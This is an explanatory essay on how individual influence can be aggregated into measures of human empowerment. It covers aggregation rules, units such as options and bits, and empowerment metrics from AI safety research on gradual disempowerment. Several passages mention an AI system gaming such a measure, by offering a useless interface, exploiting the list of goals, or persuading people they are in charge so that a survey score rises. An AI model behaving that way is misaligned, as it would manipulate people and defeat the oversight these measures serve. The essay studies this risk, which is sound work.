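# How individual influence is added up into a measure of societal empowerment

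## From many people's influence to one judgment

Aggregating influence means combining facts about what individual people can bring about into one judgment about all of them, such as that a country's citizens have more power over their lives than their grandparents had, or that humanity is losing power over its future. Economists and moral philosophers have studied the same problem for well-being since the early twentieth century, asking which of two situations is better overall, given how well each person fares in each. Some artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers have recently borrowed their methods because they fear that people will gradually lose influence to AI systems. Anyone who wants to measure such a loss, or to design a system that does not cause one, has to decide how to combine different people's influence.

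### What "humanity is empowered" can mean

The sentence "humanity is empowered" has at least four readings. It can refer to the sum of everyone's influence, the influence of a typical person, the influence of the person with the least, or what humanity can do as a body, through states, treaties and movements. One of these can easily rise while another falls. Suppose a ruler acquires the means to redirect rivers and move cities, while his subjects lose the right to choose their work. The sum may well have risen, but the typical subject and the worst-placed one have both lost influence. Whether the country as a body can do more depends on whether anyone but the ruler has any influence over what it does.

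In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe humans as disempowered when they are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". This definition fits a world in which nobody can do these things, but it gives less guidance about one in which only ten thousand of eight billion people can. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish the familiar worry that AI will concentrate power among a small group of humans from their own worry that power will pass from humans to AI systems, but their definition does not separate the two.

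Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, go further and express humanity's effective agency at a given time as a single value between 0 and 1, where 0 means no meaningful agency and 1 means strong influence. A value of 0.5 could describe a population in which everyone has a moderate say or one in which half the people decide everything. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that their interval gives a direction but not a calibrated scale, and that anyone who applies it would still have to specify how people share the influence.

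*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and applies this definition separately to individuals, coordinated groups and humanity as a whole. Some people may be in control while others in the same situation have lost it. The paper treats humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine its future, and humanity has no central authority to exercise it. Adding up what each person can do alone does not measure that capacity, because a group can sometimes do together what no member could, and sometimes cannot agree on anything.

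### Influence and options

Influence here means a person's ability to bring about outcomes they might want, whether or not they use it. A nurse who could move abroad, retrain or carry on as she is has that influence even if she never leaves her ward. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) defines human power in nearly the same way, as the capability to attain a wide range of possible goals. It considers possible goals because people's actual goals change and an observer cannot reliably identify them. Influence in this sense differs from well-being, because a prisoner content with his cell may be doing well but has very little influence.

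The simplest count of a person's influence is the number of their options, the different outcomes that the person can reliably bring about. Someone with 16 options can make any one of 16 things happen, though not all of them together. Someone with one option has no choice at all, since the same thing happens whatever they do. (Heitzig and Potham work in bits, a logarithmic unit in which each doubling of options adds one, and the change of unit can alter a ranking.)

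In Heitzig and Potham's measure, a person's power depends on how reliably they can bring about outcomes, so a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses. The measure also accounts for human error. In one of their models, a person facing a very long menu of options picks wrongly so often that adding more options lowers their power, so an AI system built to protect that power would offer a shorter menu. A right that someone holds on paper but would usually fail to exercise therefore adds less to their power than an option they can reliably use.

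The count is still crude, because sixteen brands of soap count for as much as sixteen careers. Heitzig and Potham knowingly accept something like this. Their measure depends on which states of the world people can reach and very little on what those states mean to them, and they expect it to miss some subtle aspects of power. Chin and colleagues define control more broadly, to include deciding what to aim for, so on their account a person whose aims someone else has planted could have many options but not much control. Both problems affect how much a given count is worth, and no rule for combining the counts can fix them.

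### Rules for adding people up

An aggregation rule turns a list of individual influences into one ranking or number. Take two people, Ana and Ben. The list (12, 4) stands for a situation in which Ana has 12 options and Ben has 4, and a rule has to place that list above, below or level with others, such as (8, 8). Four rules recur in the debate:

- The total rule ranks situations by the sum of everyone's influence.
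- The average rule ranks situations by that sum divided by the number of people.
- A prioritarian rule adds up influence after weighting gains more heavily the less influence a person has.
- Maximin ranks situations by the influence of the least influential person.

The prioritarian rule is a family of rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), which discusses well-being, adding up without weights gives a single ranking, while each way of setting the weights gives a different prioritarian ranking.

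All four rules take only the list of individuals' influence as input. Heitzig and Potham make this an explicit condition, which they call individualism, and mention in a footnote the alternative of starting from the collective power of groups. A drawback of individualism is that two situations with the same list are always judged equal, even if people are free to combine forces in only one of them.

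### Anonymity, improvement and the transfer principle

Theorists choose between rules by listing requirements a good rule should meet and checking which rules meet them. Adler (2024), in *Narrowly person-affecting axiology*, names three requirements as fundamental for well-being, and Heitzig and Potham impose counterparts of all three on human power.

Under anonymity, it does not matter who holds the influence. If Ana has 12 options and Ben has 4, the situation is just as good as if Ana had 4 and Ben had 12. This keeps a rule from favouring a nationality, a family or the person who wrote the rule. It also means that if a coup makes a ruler and a subject change places and alters nothing else, the situation is neither better nor worse, even if the ruler deserved to be overthrown.

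Improvement is the requirement that a situation must rank higher if at least one person gains and nobody loses. Economists call this strong Pareto. If Ana goes from 12 options to 20 while Ben stays at 4, the new situation must rank higher. Maximin does not meet the requirement in this strict form, because it compares only the lowest numbers, which are 4 in both situations, and so ranks the two as equal.

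The requirement is hard to reject for well-being but needs more care for influence, since some of what a person can bring about is done to other people. If Ana's eight new options include evicting Ben whenever she likes, Ben can no longer count on the outcomes that depend on his staying, and the second number should be lower than 4. Improvement applies only once such losses are counted. Heitzig and Potham did not examine people's capability to affect one another's power, and they name this as future work.

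Under the transfer principle, moving influence from a more to a less influential person is an improvement if it doesn't reverse their order. If Ana goes from 12 options to 10 and Ben from 4 to 6, the new situation must rank higher. The total rule fails this test because the sum is 16 either way. The principle goes back to the economists Arthur Pigou and Hugh Dalton and is usually named after them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) adopts it because an AI system that manages human power should not concentrate that power among a few people.

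The transfer principle applies only when the gain equals the loss. If Ana gives up three options and Ben gains two, the total falls from 16 to 15, and the principle alone does not determine whether the change is an improvement. Whether a gain equals a loss also depends on the unit used to measure influence.

Adler calls the transfer principle only plausible, but he does not hedge in this way about anonymity or improvement. Brunori, Ferreira and Peragine (2021), in *Prioritarianism and Equality of Opportunity*, find that some of the requirements behind prioritarian rules are in tension with equality of opportunity, and that the tension disappears if anonymity and the transfer principle are applied to fewer cases. For example, suppose Ben has 4 options because he gambled the rest away, and Ana has 12 because she trained for years. Many people who believe in equal opportunity would see less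 reason to move options from her to him than if birth had fixed both numbers, even though the list (12, 4) is the same in both cases.

### Ten people in four situations

Ten people are enough to show patterns that matter in practice, such as one big winner or a small excluded group. Each row of the table is a situation, and each number measures one person's options. The numbers are illustrative.

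| Situation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Concentration | 1,024 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shared decline | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gain with exclusion | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 1 | 1 |

In Concentration, one person has 64 times as many options as at present, and the others have two options each. In Shared decline, everyone loses half their options. In Gain with exclusion, eight people have four times their present options, and two people have no choice left.

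Readers can test their own view by ranking the four situations from best to worst before applying any rule. Improvement ranks only one of the six pairs, placing Present above Shared decline because all ten people have more in Present. In each of the other five pairs, some people do better and others do worse, even after reshuffling people as anonymity allows. Ranking those pairs requires weighing one person's gain against another's loss. The four rules do this in different ways and do not all produce the same order.

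### How much influence, and how evenly people share it

Discussions of empowerment often fail to distinguish how much influence people have from how evenly they share it. Present and Shared decline differ only in the total amount of influence. Each person holds a tenth of that total in both cases, so a measure based only on shares gives both the same value.

*Power Accretion in Social Systems* (2019) contains a measure of this type. Each person's power is a share *w*, the shares add up to one, and unevenness is the sum of the squared distances between each share and the average share:

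W² = Σ (wᵢ − 1/N)²

where N is the number of people. With ten people W² runs from 0, when all shares are equal, to 0.9, when one person holds everything. For the options in the table, Present and Shared decline both score 0, and Concentration scores about 0.87. Gain with exclusion scores about 0.02, which is close to perfect evenness although two people have lost all choice. The reason is that nobody's share there lies more than a tenth away from the average. So even the narrower question of evenness has more than one answer, depending on how much a measure responds to a few people at the bottom.

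Evenness alone is a poor guide to which outcome is better. Someone who valued only evenness would welcome a move from (12, 4) to (4, 4), in which Ana loses eight options and Ben gains none. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the Levelling Down Objection. It also applies to people who care about the total and would reject the move on balance. If they think inequality is bad in itself, they must accept that the move is better in one respect.

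The amount of influence is also ambiguous, since it can mean how much people have or how much they have compared with non-humans. Kulveit and colleagues call disempowerment relative when humans keep considerable wealth and purchasing power but play a smaller part in economic decisions compared with AI systems, and absolute when humans struggle to meet even basic needs. The table records only what each person can bring about, so relative disempowerment would appear there only where it left people with fewer options.

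A single score can still combine amount and evenness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the Decomposition Theorem, which covers any ranking that satisfies anonymity, improvement and the transfer principle and does not change abruptly when the numbers change slightly. Every such ranking is equivalent to ranking by the sum minus some measure of inequality. Suppose, for illustration, that a prioritarian rule adds up the square roots of people's options. The list (16, 4) then scores 4 + 2 = 6, and the list (9, 9) scores 3 + 3 = 6. The rule treats an uneven total of 20 as equal to an even total of 18, so it deducts 2 for inequality. Because the score stays at 6 when one person loses seven options and the other gains five, a reader who sees only the score cannot tell whether this has happened, which is a good reason to publish the sum beside it.

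## Units in which influence can be measured

The total rule ranks Concentration above Present (1,042 to 160) when influence is counted in options, but below it (19 to 40) when the same people's influence is counted in bits.

| Situation | Options per person | Bits per person | Total options | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 16 for all ten | 4 for all ten | 160 | 40 |
| Concentration | 1,024 for one, 2 for nine | 10 for one, 1 for nine | 1,042 | 19 |
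| Shared decline | 8 for all ten | 3 for all ten | 80 | 30 |
| Gain with exclusion | 64 for eight, 1 for two | 6 for eight, 0 for two | 514 | 48 |

Concentration comes first of the four in options and last in bits.

### Options against bits

The main reason for using bits is that they add when independent choices are combined, whereas the numbers of options multiply. Someone who can choose among four jobs and, separately, among four towns can bring about 4 × 4 = 16 combinations, which in bits is 2 + 2 = 4. Heitzig and Potham require that if a person acts in two settings that do not affect each other, their power in both must equal the sum of their power in each.

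Because of the same property, a sum of bits corresponds to a number of combined outcomes. If people's choices never interfered with one another, the ten people in Present could bring about 2⁴⁰ different combined outcomes (about 1.1 trillion), and the ten in Concentration could bring about 2¹⁹ (524,288). These figures are idealised because real choices interfere constantly. For example, two people cannot both take the same job.

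The objection to measuring influence in bits is that bits compress large amounts of it. Going from 512 options to 1,024 counts as much as going from one option to two. In Concentration, the winner gains 6 bits and each of the other nine people loses 3, so two losers are enough to cancel the winner's gain. Counted in options, the winner gains 1,008 and each loser loses 14, so cancelling the gain would take 72 losers. Someone who thinks a ruler's thousandth option adds as much influence as a subject's second will prefer to count options. Adding up bits implicitly gives extra weight to people with little influence, which a prioritarian rule does explicitly.

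The meaning of the transfer principle also depends on the unit. When Ana goes from 12 options to 10 and Ben from 4 to 6, she loses as many options as he gains, but she loses 0.26 bits and he gains 0.58. Heitzig and Potham state the principle in bits. On their version, moving one bit from a person with 1,024 options to a person with 2 is an improvement, although it leaves them with 512 and 4, which is 510 fewer options in total.

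### Influence as channel capacity

Counting options is straightforward when each action has one known result. Outside simple examples, as Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, pointed out, several actions can have the same result and one action can have several. They borrowed a solution from information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. A person's choice of actions is the message, the later state of the world is what arrives at the other end, and the person's empowerment is the capacity of the line:

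E = max MI(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of actions and S is what the person senses a fixed number of steps later. MI is their mutual information, the average number of bits that S contains about A. The maximum runs over all the ways the person could choose A. Salge, Glackin and Polani stress in *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013) that it describes what the person could do.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives empowerment as zero bits when an agent's actions do nothing and log₂ N bits when the agent can perfectly select any of N distinguishable states. Sixteen reliable options therefore give 4 bits, as in the table, and unreliable options give less. A two-position switch that produces the intended result nine times in ten, and the opposite result otherwise, has a capacity of about 0.53 bits, compared with 1 bit for a perfect switch.

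Klyubin and colleagues deliberately measured influence by what the agent itself can sense. They point out that a neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but a patient who never perceives the result will never know of this control. By this measure, a resident whose letter stopped a motorway had no influence over the road if the resident never learns of it. Heitzig and Potham instead describe the same measure as the influence of human actions on states of the environment, which would include the letter's effect. The amount of influence measured also depends on how many steps ahead the observer looks.

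A more serious difficulty is that channel capacity ignores what a person might want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example with four possible goals and three time steps, in which a robot can offer a person one of two interfaces. The first is a board of seven switches that affect nothing the person could care about. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 distinguishable histories, or 9 bits. The second lets the person attain any of the four goals for certain, but allows only 13 distinguishable histories (one of four goals reached at one of three steps, or none reached), or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's channel capacity would choose the useless board, and adding switches or steps would widen the gap without limit.

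The example is deliberately extreme. To test more ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each and ranked the states twice, once by capacity and once by a score that rises with the person's ability to attain goals. The rank correlation averaged 0.58, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. They add that the setup favoured agreement, because every outcome counted as a possible goal and there were no useless switches.

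In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained artificial agents to seek states from which they could carry out many different skills. They found that an agent can score highly by disturbing meaningless variables that it controls. In Crafter, a survival game, they therefore counted only control over the agent's inventory. They left out health and hunger because full control over health would include the skill of lowering it. Anyone measuring human influence this way would also have to choose which parts of life count, and that choice would affect the result.

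Ji and colleagues also note that exact calculation is feasible only in small settings, and that solving the maximisation approximately gives a lower bound. An estimate for a real person would probably be a lower bound too. If the estimates fall further short for people with complicated lives than for people with simple ones, the errors would not cancel in a sum.

The measure was also designed for one agent, and *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) states that it does not extend directly to several agents who interact. What Ana can bring about depends on what Ben does, so measuring ten people's capacities separately requires ten sets of assumptions about everybody else. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27 to 56 per cent of the computer-generated environments,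 although measuring only the assisted person would have shown a gain.

### Influence as the ability to attain goals

Heitzig and Potham start from goals instead. They represent a goal as a set of states of the world in which it counts as attained, and for each goal they define a capability, C, which is the discounted probability that the person would attain the goal if they pursued it. The calculation works backwards from the end:

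- If the goal already holds, C is 1.
- If the process has ended without it, C is 0.
- Otherwise C is the average of its values in the possible next states, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1.

With a discount factor of 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in two steps has a C of 0.81. The averages depend on a model of how the person would pursue the goal, including mistakes, and on assumptions about how other people and the AI system behave. For example, scrambling the keys on a keyboard leaves channel capacity unchanged, because each key still has its own distinct effect, but C falls sharply for a typist who keeps typing as before.

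Heitzig and Potham's requirements allow a family of formulas for C. Heitzig and Potham chose the simplest one and call that choice pragmatic. They do not claim to have proved that C must take this form.

They then combine the capabilities for all possible goals into the person's individual power, I, in bits:

I = log₂ (C₁^ζ + C₂^ζ + … + Cₙ^ζ)

The parameter ζ (zeta) sets how strongly the measure favours reliable goals over unreliable ones. Leaving delay aside, someone who can attain any of four goals with certainty has I = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If each attempt succeeds only half the time and ζ is 2, each goal contributes 0.5² = 0.25. The four contributions sum to 1, so I = log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

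Heitzig and Potham set ζ above 1 because they require that shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one should increase power. If ζ were 1, four goals at 50 per cent each would count for as much as two certain goals. Suppose one person would succeed half the time at either of two goals, and another would succeed 90 per cent of the time at one and 10 per cent at the other. With ζ equal to 1, both score 1. With ζ equal to 2, they score 0.5 and 0.82, so the second person has more power. This axiom reverses the transfer principle, since Heitzig and Potham want influence spread out among people but concentrated among one person's goals.

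The axiom requires only that ζ be greater than 1, and the argument for setting it to 2 is looser. Suppose k outcomes each occur with probability 1/k whatever the person does. Then I equals (1 − ζ) log₂ k, which is −log₂ k at ζ = 2. Full control over the k outcomes gives log₂ k, so the two values are symmetric around zero. Heitzig and Potham find this symmetry natural because the person decides everything under full control, while chance decides everything here.

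The table below compares the two measures for one person and four possible outcomes. The figures in the second row assume that failed attempts spread evenly over the other three outcomes.

| What the person can do | Channel capacity | I with ζ = 1 | I with ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bring about any of the four for sure | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Bring about any of the four half the time | 0.21 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
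| Nothing, and each outcome has a 25% chance | 0 bits | 0 bits | −2 bits |
| Nothing, and the same outcome always occurs | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the last column, a person who can double the odds of whatever they want scores no higher than a person whose outcome is fixed. Some readers will see this as a flaw, because only the first person has influence in the ordinary sense. The result follows from treating uncertainty itself as a loss of power. Negative scores occur only in simplified cases like these. In the full measure, the person's present situation must satisfy at least one possible goal, which keeps I at zero or above.

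The weak point of I is the list of goals, which Heitzig and Potham concede can distort the result, for instance if it splits some goals into many more variations than others. A list with 16 holiday destinations and a single entry for leaving an abusive employer would give 4 bits to someone who can go on any of the holidays, and taking away their ability to leave the employer would barely change the score. Overlap also matters, because two goals that come true whatever the person does count for one bit on their own. Heitzig and Potham's earlier paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, considers lists in which every possible course of events fulfils exactly one goal, which would remove the overlap.

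Heitzig and Potham suggest treating every state in the AI system's model of the world as a possible goal, instead of listing goals by hand. The measured influence then depends on how finely the model divides the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising this kind of measure could exploit the choice of goals, and they regard none of the measures they study as a safe objective on its own. The danger is smaller for a statistical office that only tracks influence, but two offices with different lists still could not compare their results.

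### Influence as a share

Another approach is to divide all influence, including that of AI systems, into shares that add up to one. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of this kind for detecting disempowerment: the AI share of gross domestic product, counted separately from labour and capital; the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems; and the proportion of widely consumed content created mainly by humans. Governments and researchers could estimate these figures without modelling each person's possible futures, which is a considerable advantage over channel capacity and I.

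The human total is then one minus the AI share. If AI systems have 20 per cent, humans have 80 per cent, whether ten people have 8 per cent each or one person has all 80. Suppose AI systems hold 40 options of their own alongside the ten people. Humans then hold 160 of 200 options in Present, or 80 per cent, and 1,042 of 1,082 in Concentration, or 96 per cent. A government that tracked only the human share would record Concentration as a gain for humanity.

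Measuring influence as a share of the total captures relative disempowerment. If all ten people keep their 16 options while the AI systems grow from 40 options to 1,440, the human share of all options falls from 80 to 10 per cent. Whether this is a loss depends on what the AI systems do with their options. If they take nothing from anyone, the falling share is only a warning that people might lose influence later.

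It is also hard to decide which influence belongs to the AI systems. If software makes all of a company's purchasing decisions, the owners may have given up control over purchasing, or the software may just be quickly carrying out their wishes. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the ability to change the objectives and rules, but that formal authority could survive after effective influence has disappeared. A count of decisions cannot distinguish these cases without evidence about whether people can still overrule the system and sometimes do.

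### What people say about their own influence

Researchers can also ask people how much influence they feel they have. The World Values Survey, a long-running international study, asks respondents to rate from 1 to 10 how much freedom of choice and control they feel they have over the way their lives turn out. This method requires no list of goals or model of behaviour, and respondents decide for themselves which parts of life matter.

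The answers measure perceived influence, which can differ from actual influence. Someone who has never wanted to leave her village may report complete control and not notice when the border closes. The scale also has a ceiling, so a person who already answers 10 cannot report that their options have doubled. The step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 7 to 8, but averaging the answers treats all steps as equal.

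Economists who treat reported happiness as a direct measure of well-being face the same problem. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *Fair Utilitarianism*, write that this method assumes people's perceptions are comparable, which they consider far from obvious. Surveys of influence carry a further risk, because an AI system could raise the survey figure by persuading people they were in charge, without giving them any new options.

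### What each rule needs from its data

Some of these measures support more kinds of comparison than others, and aggregation rules differ in which comparisons they require. Economists, chiefly Amartya Sen, Kevin Roberts, and Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, worked out these requirements for well-being in the 1970s and around 1980. They changed the numbers representing well-being in ways that preserved the information an observer has, then checked whether a rule still gave the same result.

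Suppose an observer knows only who has less influence than whom. Any relabelling that keeps everyone in the same order is then equally good, and maximin gives the same answer under all of them. Converting options to bits is one such relabelling. The lowest figures in Present, Shared decline, Concentration and Gain with exclusion are 16, 8, 2 and 1 options, or 4, 3, 1 and 0 bits, so maximin ranks them the same way in either unit. The total rule reverses its ranking of Present and Concentration when the unit changes, so it needs more information than who has less influence than whom.

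The total rule requires gains and losses to be comparable between people, but not levels, provided the same people exist in every situation. If an observer mistakenly adds 20 to every figure for Ben, the lists (12, 4) and (9, 9) become (12, 24) and (9, 29). The second total is still larger by 2, so the total rule ranks the lists as before. Maximin now ranks the first list higher because Ana appears worst placed in both, although Ben is really the worst placed in the first and does better in the second. D'Aspremont and Gevers proved in 1977 that if observers can compare gains between people but not levels, the total rule is the only one that satisfies anonymity, improvement and some technical conditions.

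A prioritarian rule needs both, since it weights each gain by the level at which it occurs. Its ranking can also depend on where the scale starts. The square-root rule scores the lists (16, 4) and (9, 9) equally, at 6, and they remain tied if every number is multiplied by four. But if the observer counts only alternatives to what would happen anyway, someone with no choice has 0 instead of 1. The lists become (15, 3) and (8, 8), and the even one scores higher, 5.7 to 5.6. Heitzig and Potham build a related requirement into their own rule, that the ranking must not change if a delay takes the same number of bits from everyone.

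| Rule | What the data must show | Can a change from options to bits alter the ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Who has less than whom | No |
| Threshold rule | Who reaches the minimum | No, if the minimum is converted too |
| Total and average, same people throughout | How one person's gain compares with another's loss | Yes |
| Prioritarian rule | Levels as well as gains and losses | Yes |

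Survey answers are therefore a weak basis for totalling influence, though they might support a threshold rule if respondents understood the threshold the same way.

### Comparing one person's influence with another's

All the rules in the table assume that observers can make some comparison between people. Sen showed in 1970 that without such comparisons Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem still applies, even if observers can measure exactly how large each person's own gains are. Any rule that meets Arrow's conditions then lets one person's ranking decide for everybody.

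Fleurbaey and Zuber describe four proposals for comparing well-being, and each has a possible counterpart for influence. The oldest, from Francis Edgeworth in 1881, gives equal value to the smallest differences that people can notice. If people notice proportional changes, so that going from 20 options to 22 is about as noticeable as going from 200 to 220, this leads to a unit something like bits. Another proposal, to use survey answers, has the weaknesses already described. John Harsanyi proposed imagining people who do not know who they will be and must choose between lives, such as Ana's life with her options and Ben's with his. He assumed that everyone in that position would have the same preferences, but critics dispute this.

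The last proposal rescales each person's numbers so that their worst case is 0 and their best is 1. When the ten people's numbers are rescaled across the four situations, the winner in Concentration gains less than 1 point from 1,008 extra options, and Concentration comes last with a total of 1.1, against 3.6 for Present. But the ninth person's figures run only from 1 to 16 and the first person's from 8 to 1,024, so an option for the ninth counts about 68 times as much as one for the first, only because the ninth never had a chance of anything better. Adding a fifth situation, in which the ninth person had 1,024 options, would remove most of that advantage and could change how the original four compare. Arrow raised this objection for well-being.

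Fleurbaey and Zuber would instead treat everyone at the poverty line as equally well off, and a small gain there as equally valuable for each person. A counterpart for influence would set a minimum, such as being able to leave a job, a home or a relationship, and treat a small gain at that minimum as equally important for everyone. The comparison would then depend on where the line is set, which people can at least debate in public.

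Heitzig and Potham avoid most of this because C is a probability. A 70 per cent chance of finding work gives Ana and Ben the same value of C, and since no capability can exceed 1, nobody can dominate the sum by wanting things very intensely. In this respect, influence is easier to compare than well-being. The comparison still requires the same list of goals for both people, or equally detailed lists. If Ana's list distinguishes 32 careers and Ben's groups the same careers into 8, she scores 2 bits higher although both can enter all of them. A shared list removes that error, but it may fit one person's life better than the other's. For example, a list drawn up by city dwellers could have fifty entries for careers and one for grazing land.

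## Total influence, and whether gains for a few can offset losses for many

When influence is counted in options, the total rule ranks Concentration first, then Gain with exclusion, Present and Shared decline. Each total equals the 160 options of Present, plus what people gain, minus what they lose. If influence is counted in bits instead, Concentration ranks last.

| Situation | Gains compared with Present | Losses compared with Present | Total options |
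|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | 1,008 (one person) | 126 (nine people) | 1,042 |
| Gain with exclusion | 384 (eight people) | 30 (two people) | 514 |
| Present | none | none | 160 |
| Shared decline | none | 80 (ten people) | 80 |

The winner in Concentration holds 98 per cent of all options, so its ranking depends on that one person's options. Concentration would still rank above Present if the winner had only 143 options, and above Gain with exclusion if the winner had 512. If the other nine people lost the last choice they have, the total would fall only from 1,042 to 1,033. In Gain with exclusion, eight people gain far more than is needed to rank it above Present under the total rule. If they had gone from 16 options to 20 instead of 64, the total would be 162, which is still higher than in Present, although two people would have no choice left.

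### The offsetting argument

The case for this ranking rests on three premises:

1. Equal amounts of influence count equally, whoever holds them.
2. The amounts add up.
3. A larger sum means a more empowered society.

If there is no limit to how much influence one person can have, a large enough gain for one person outweighs the losses of any given number of others.

The premise that equal amounts count equally is stronger than anonymity, which still allows an option to count for more when the person who gains it has few options. The premise rules this out, so anyone who accepts the transfer principle must reject the argument, at least in the unit to which they apply the principle.

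However, much ordinary policy depends on letting some people's gains offset other people's losses. When a government ends a guild's monopoly on a trade, the guild's members lose influence and everyone who wants to enter the trade gains some. If gains could never offset losses, hardly any reform would count as an improvement, because somebody nearly always loses. The total rule favours a change whenever the gains add up to more than the losses, whether many people gain a little and a few lose a lot or the reverse.

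### Whether the millionth option matters as much as the second

A worker with one possible employer has to accept that employer's terms. With a second, the worker can leave, and the threat of leaving may improve the terms even for a worker who stays. A millionth possible employer makes no difference the worker would notice. A defender of the total rule might answer that a head of government's millionth option could be a vaccination programme. But the programme matters mainly because of what it does for other people, and if it enables them to do more, their own figures already include the benefit.

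In *Libertarianism and Liberty, Part 3*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski doubts that anyone can add up freedom in this way. He discusses Will Kymlicka's comparison of London with communist Albania. Londoners could vote and practise their religion, while Albanians could do neither but had few traffic lights. Zwolinski imagines a count in which red lights stop people from doing what they want 18,623,545 times a year, and the denial of the vote does so 42,658 times. By that count, traffic lights restrict freedom more than dictatorship does. Counting kinds of action instead of single acts would change the result, but it is unclear whether the right to marry the person of one's choice covers one action or an enormous number of them. Zwolinski also asks why religious freedom should carry no more weight than the freedom to count blades of grass.

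Counting the outcomes people can reliably bring about, instead of the acts they are permitted, avoids part of this problem. Traffic lights forbid many movements, but they may add options by helping drivers reach more places on time. The objection that some freedoms are worth more than others still applies.

*Responding to Zwolinski on Freedom* argues that the size of a loss of freedom depends on how much it matters to the victim, so quantity and quality are not fully distinct. On this view, losing the vote counts for more than waiting at a red light. Gains and losses can still be added up, but whoever adds them has to know what matters to each person, and people who care intensely about every small restriction would receive the most weight.

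### Influence over other people

The winner's 1,024 options in Concentration could consist almost entirely of power over the other nine people. For example, the winner might make one yes-or-no decision about their own life and one about each other person's life, such as whether that person may keep their home. These ten decisions have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combined outcomes.

Now suppose that each of the nine decisions about other people passes to the person it concerns. The winner is left with 2 options. Each of the others goes from 2 options to 4, because they can combine the new decision with the choice they already had. The total falls from 1,042 to 38, although there are nineteen yes-or-no decisions both before and after. Options multiply when one person makes several decisions but are only added across different people, so a total of options favours giving all the decisions to one person. Measuring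 influence in bits removes this bias, since the total is 19 either way, but that total still doesn't rise when people gain control over their own homes.

Zwolinski makes a similar point about the abolition of slavery in the United States. Abolition freed about 12 per cent of the population, but it also ended the slave-owners' freedom to force people to work, restrain them and beat them without legal interference. Zwolinski thinks it was right to take this freedom away, but he insists that it was a freedom, because freedom and justice are different things. Finding the net effect would mean subtracting the owners' losses from the slaves' gains, and he doubts that there is a unit for doing so. Such a sum could also count abolition as a large loss. If the winner in the ten-person example owned the other nine and abolition gave them those decisions, the total number of options would fall from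 1,042 to 38.

A defender of the total rule could leave out all influence that consists of deciding for other people. Everyone in this version of Concentration would then have 2 options, and it would rank last with a total of 20. But many decisions affect both the person who makes them and others. An employer who closes her shop ends her own business and nine people's jobs, and someone would have to decide which part of that option counts.

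### The influence monster

Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), imagined a "utility monster", a being that gains more happiness from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Anyone who wanted to maximise total happiness would have to sacrifice everyone to it. A utilitarian can reply that no such being exists and that people probably don't differ so much in their capacity for happiness. This reply is weaker for influence, since people already differ enormously in what they can bring about. A person with ordinary psychology could play the monster's role if they had the means to turn other people's losses of influence into larger gains of their own.

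If influence is counted in options, the person with the most options easily becomes such a monster, because each additional independent yes-or-no decision doubles a person's options. It adds 2 options for someone who has 2, and 1,024 for someone who has 1,024. If each of the nine losers in Concentration handed their last such decision to the winner, each loser would go from 2 options to 1, and the winner from 1,024 to 2¹⁹ = 524,288. The total would rise from 1,042 to 524,297. If decisions can change hands in this way, the total is largest when one person makes all of them.

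Heitzig and Potham's ceiling on capabilities keeps people with intense wants from becoming utility monsters. But the ceiling applies to each goal separately, so someone who can attain a vast number of goals could still dominate the sum. A separate axiom limits how far one person's gain can make up for another's loss.

Defenders of the total rule can also reply that concentration often shrinks the total, because one person can make use of only so many options. Heitzig and Potham's model of menus gives this reply some precision. Suppose a person chooses one item from a menu of k items and is e^β times as likely to pick the item they want as any particular other item. Their power is then greatest when

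k = (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1)

where ζ again sets how strongly the measure favours reliable goals. With β = 5 and ζ = 2, the person is about 148 times as likely to pick the right item as any given wrong one, and the best menu has about 147 items. They then succeed about half the time and have 5.2 bits of power, as much as 37 perfectly reliable options would give. A menu of 1,000 items would give them only 4.1 bits, the equivalent of 17 reliable options. If the winner in Concentration had the equivalent of 37 options and the others still had 2 each, the total would be 55, well below Present.

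This reply assumes that the winner chooses from a single long menu. If the same person instead answered ten yes-or-no questions, and was 148 times as likely to answer each one correctly as wrongly, all ten answers would be right about 94 per cent of the time. That is equivalent to having about 895 reliable options. Advisers, staff and software can break a long menu into short questions, so human error may do little to limit a winner who has good help.

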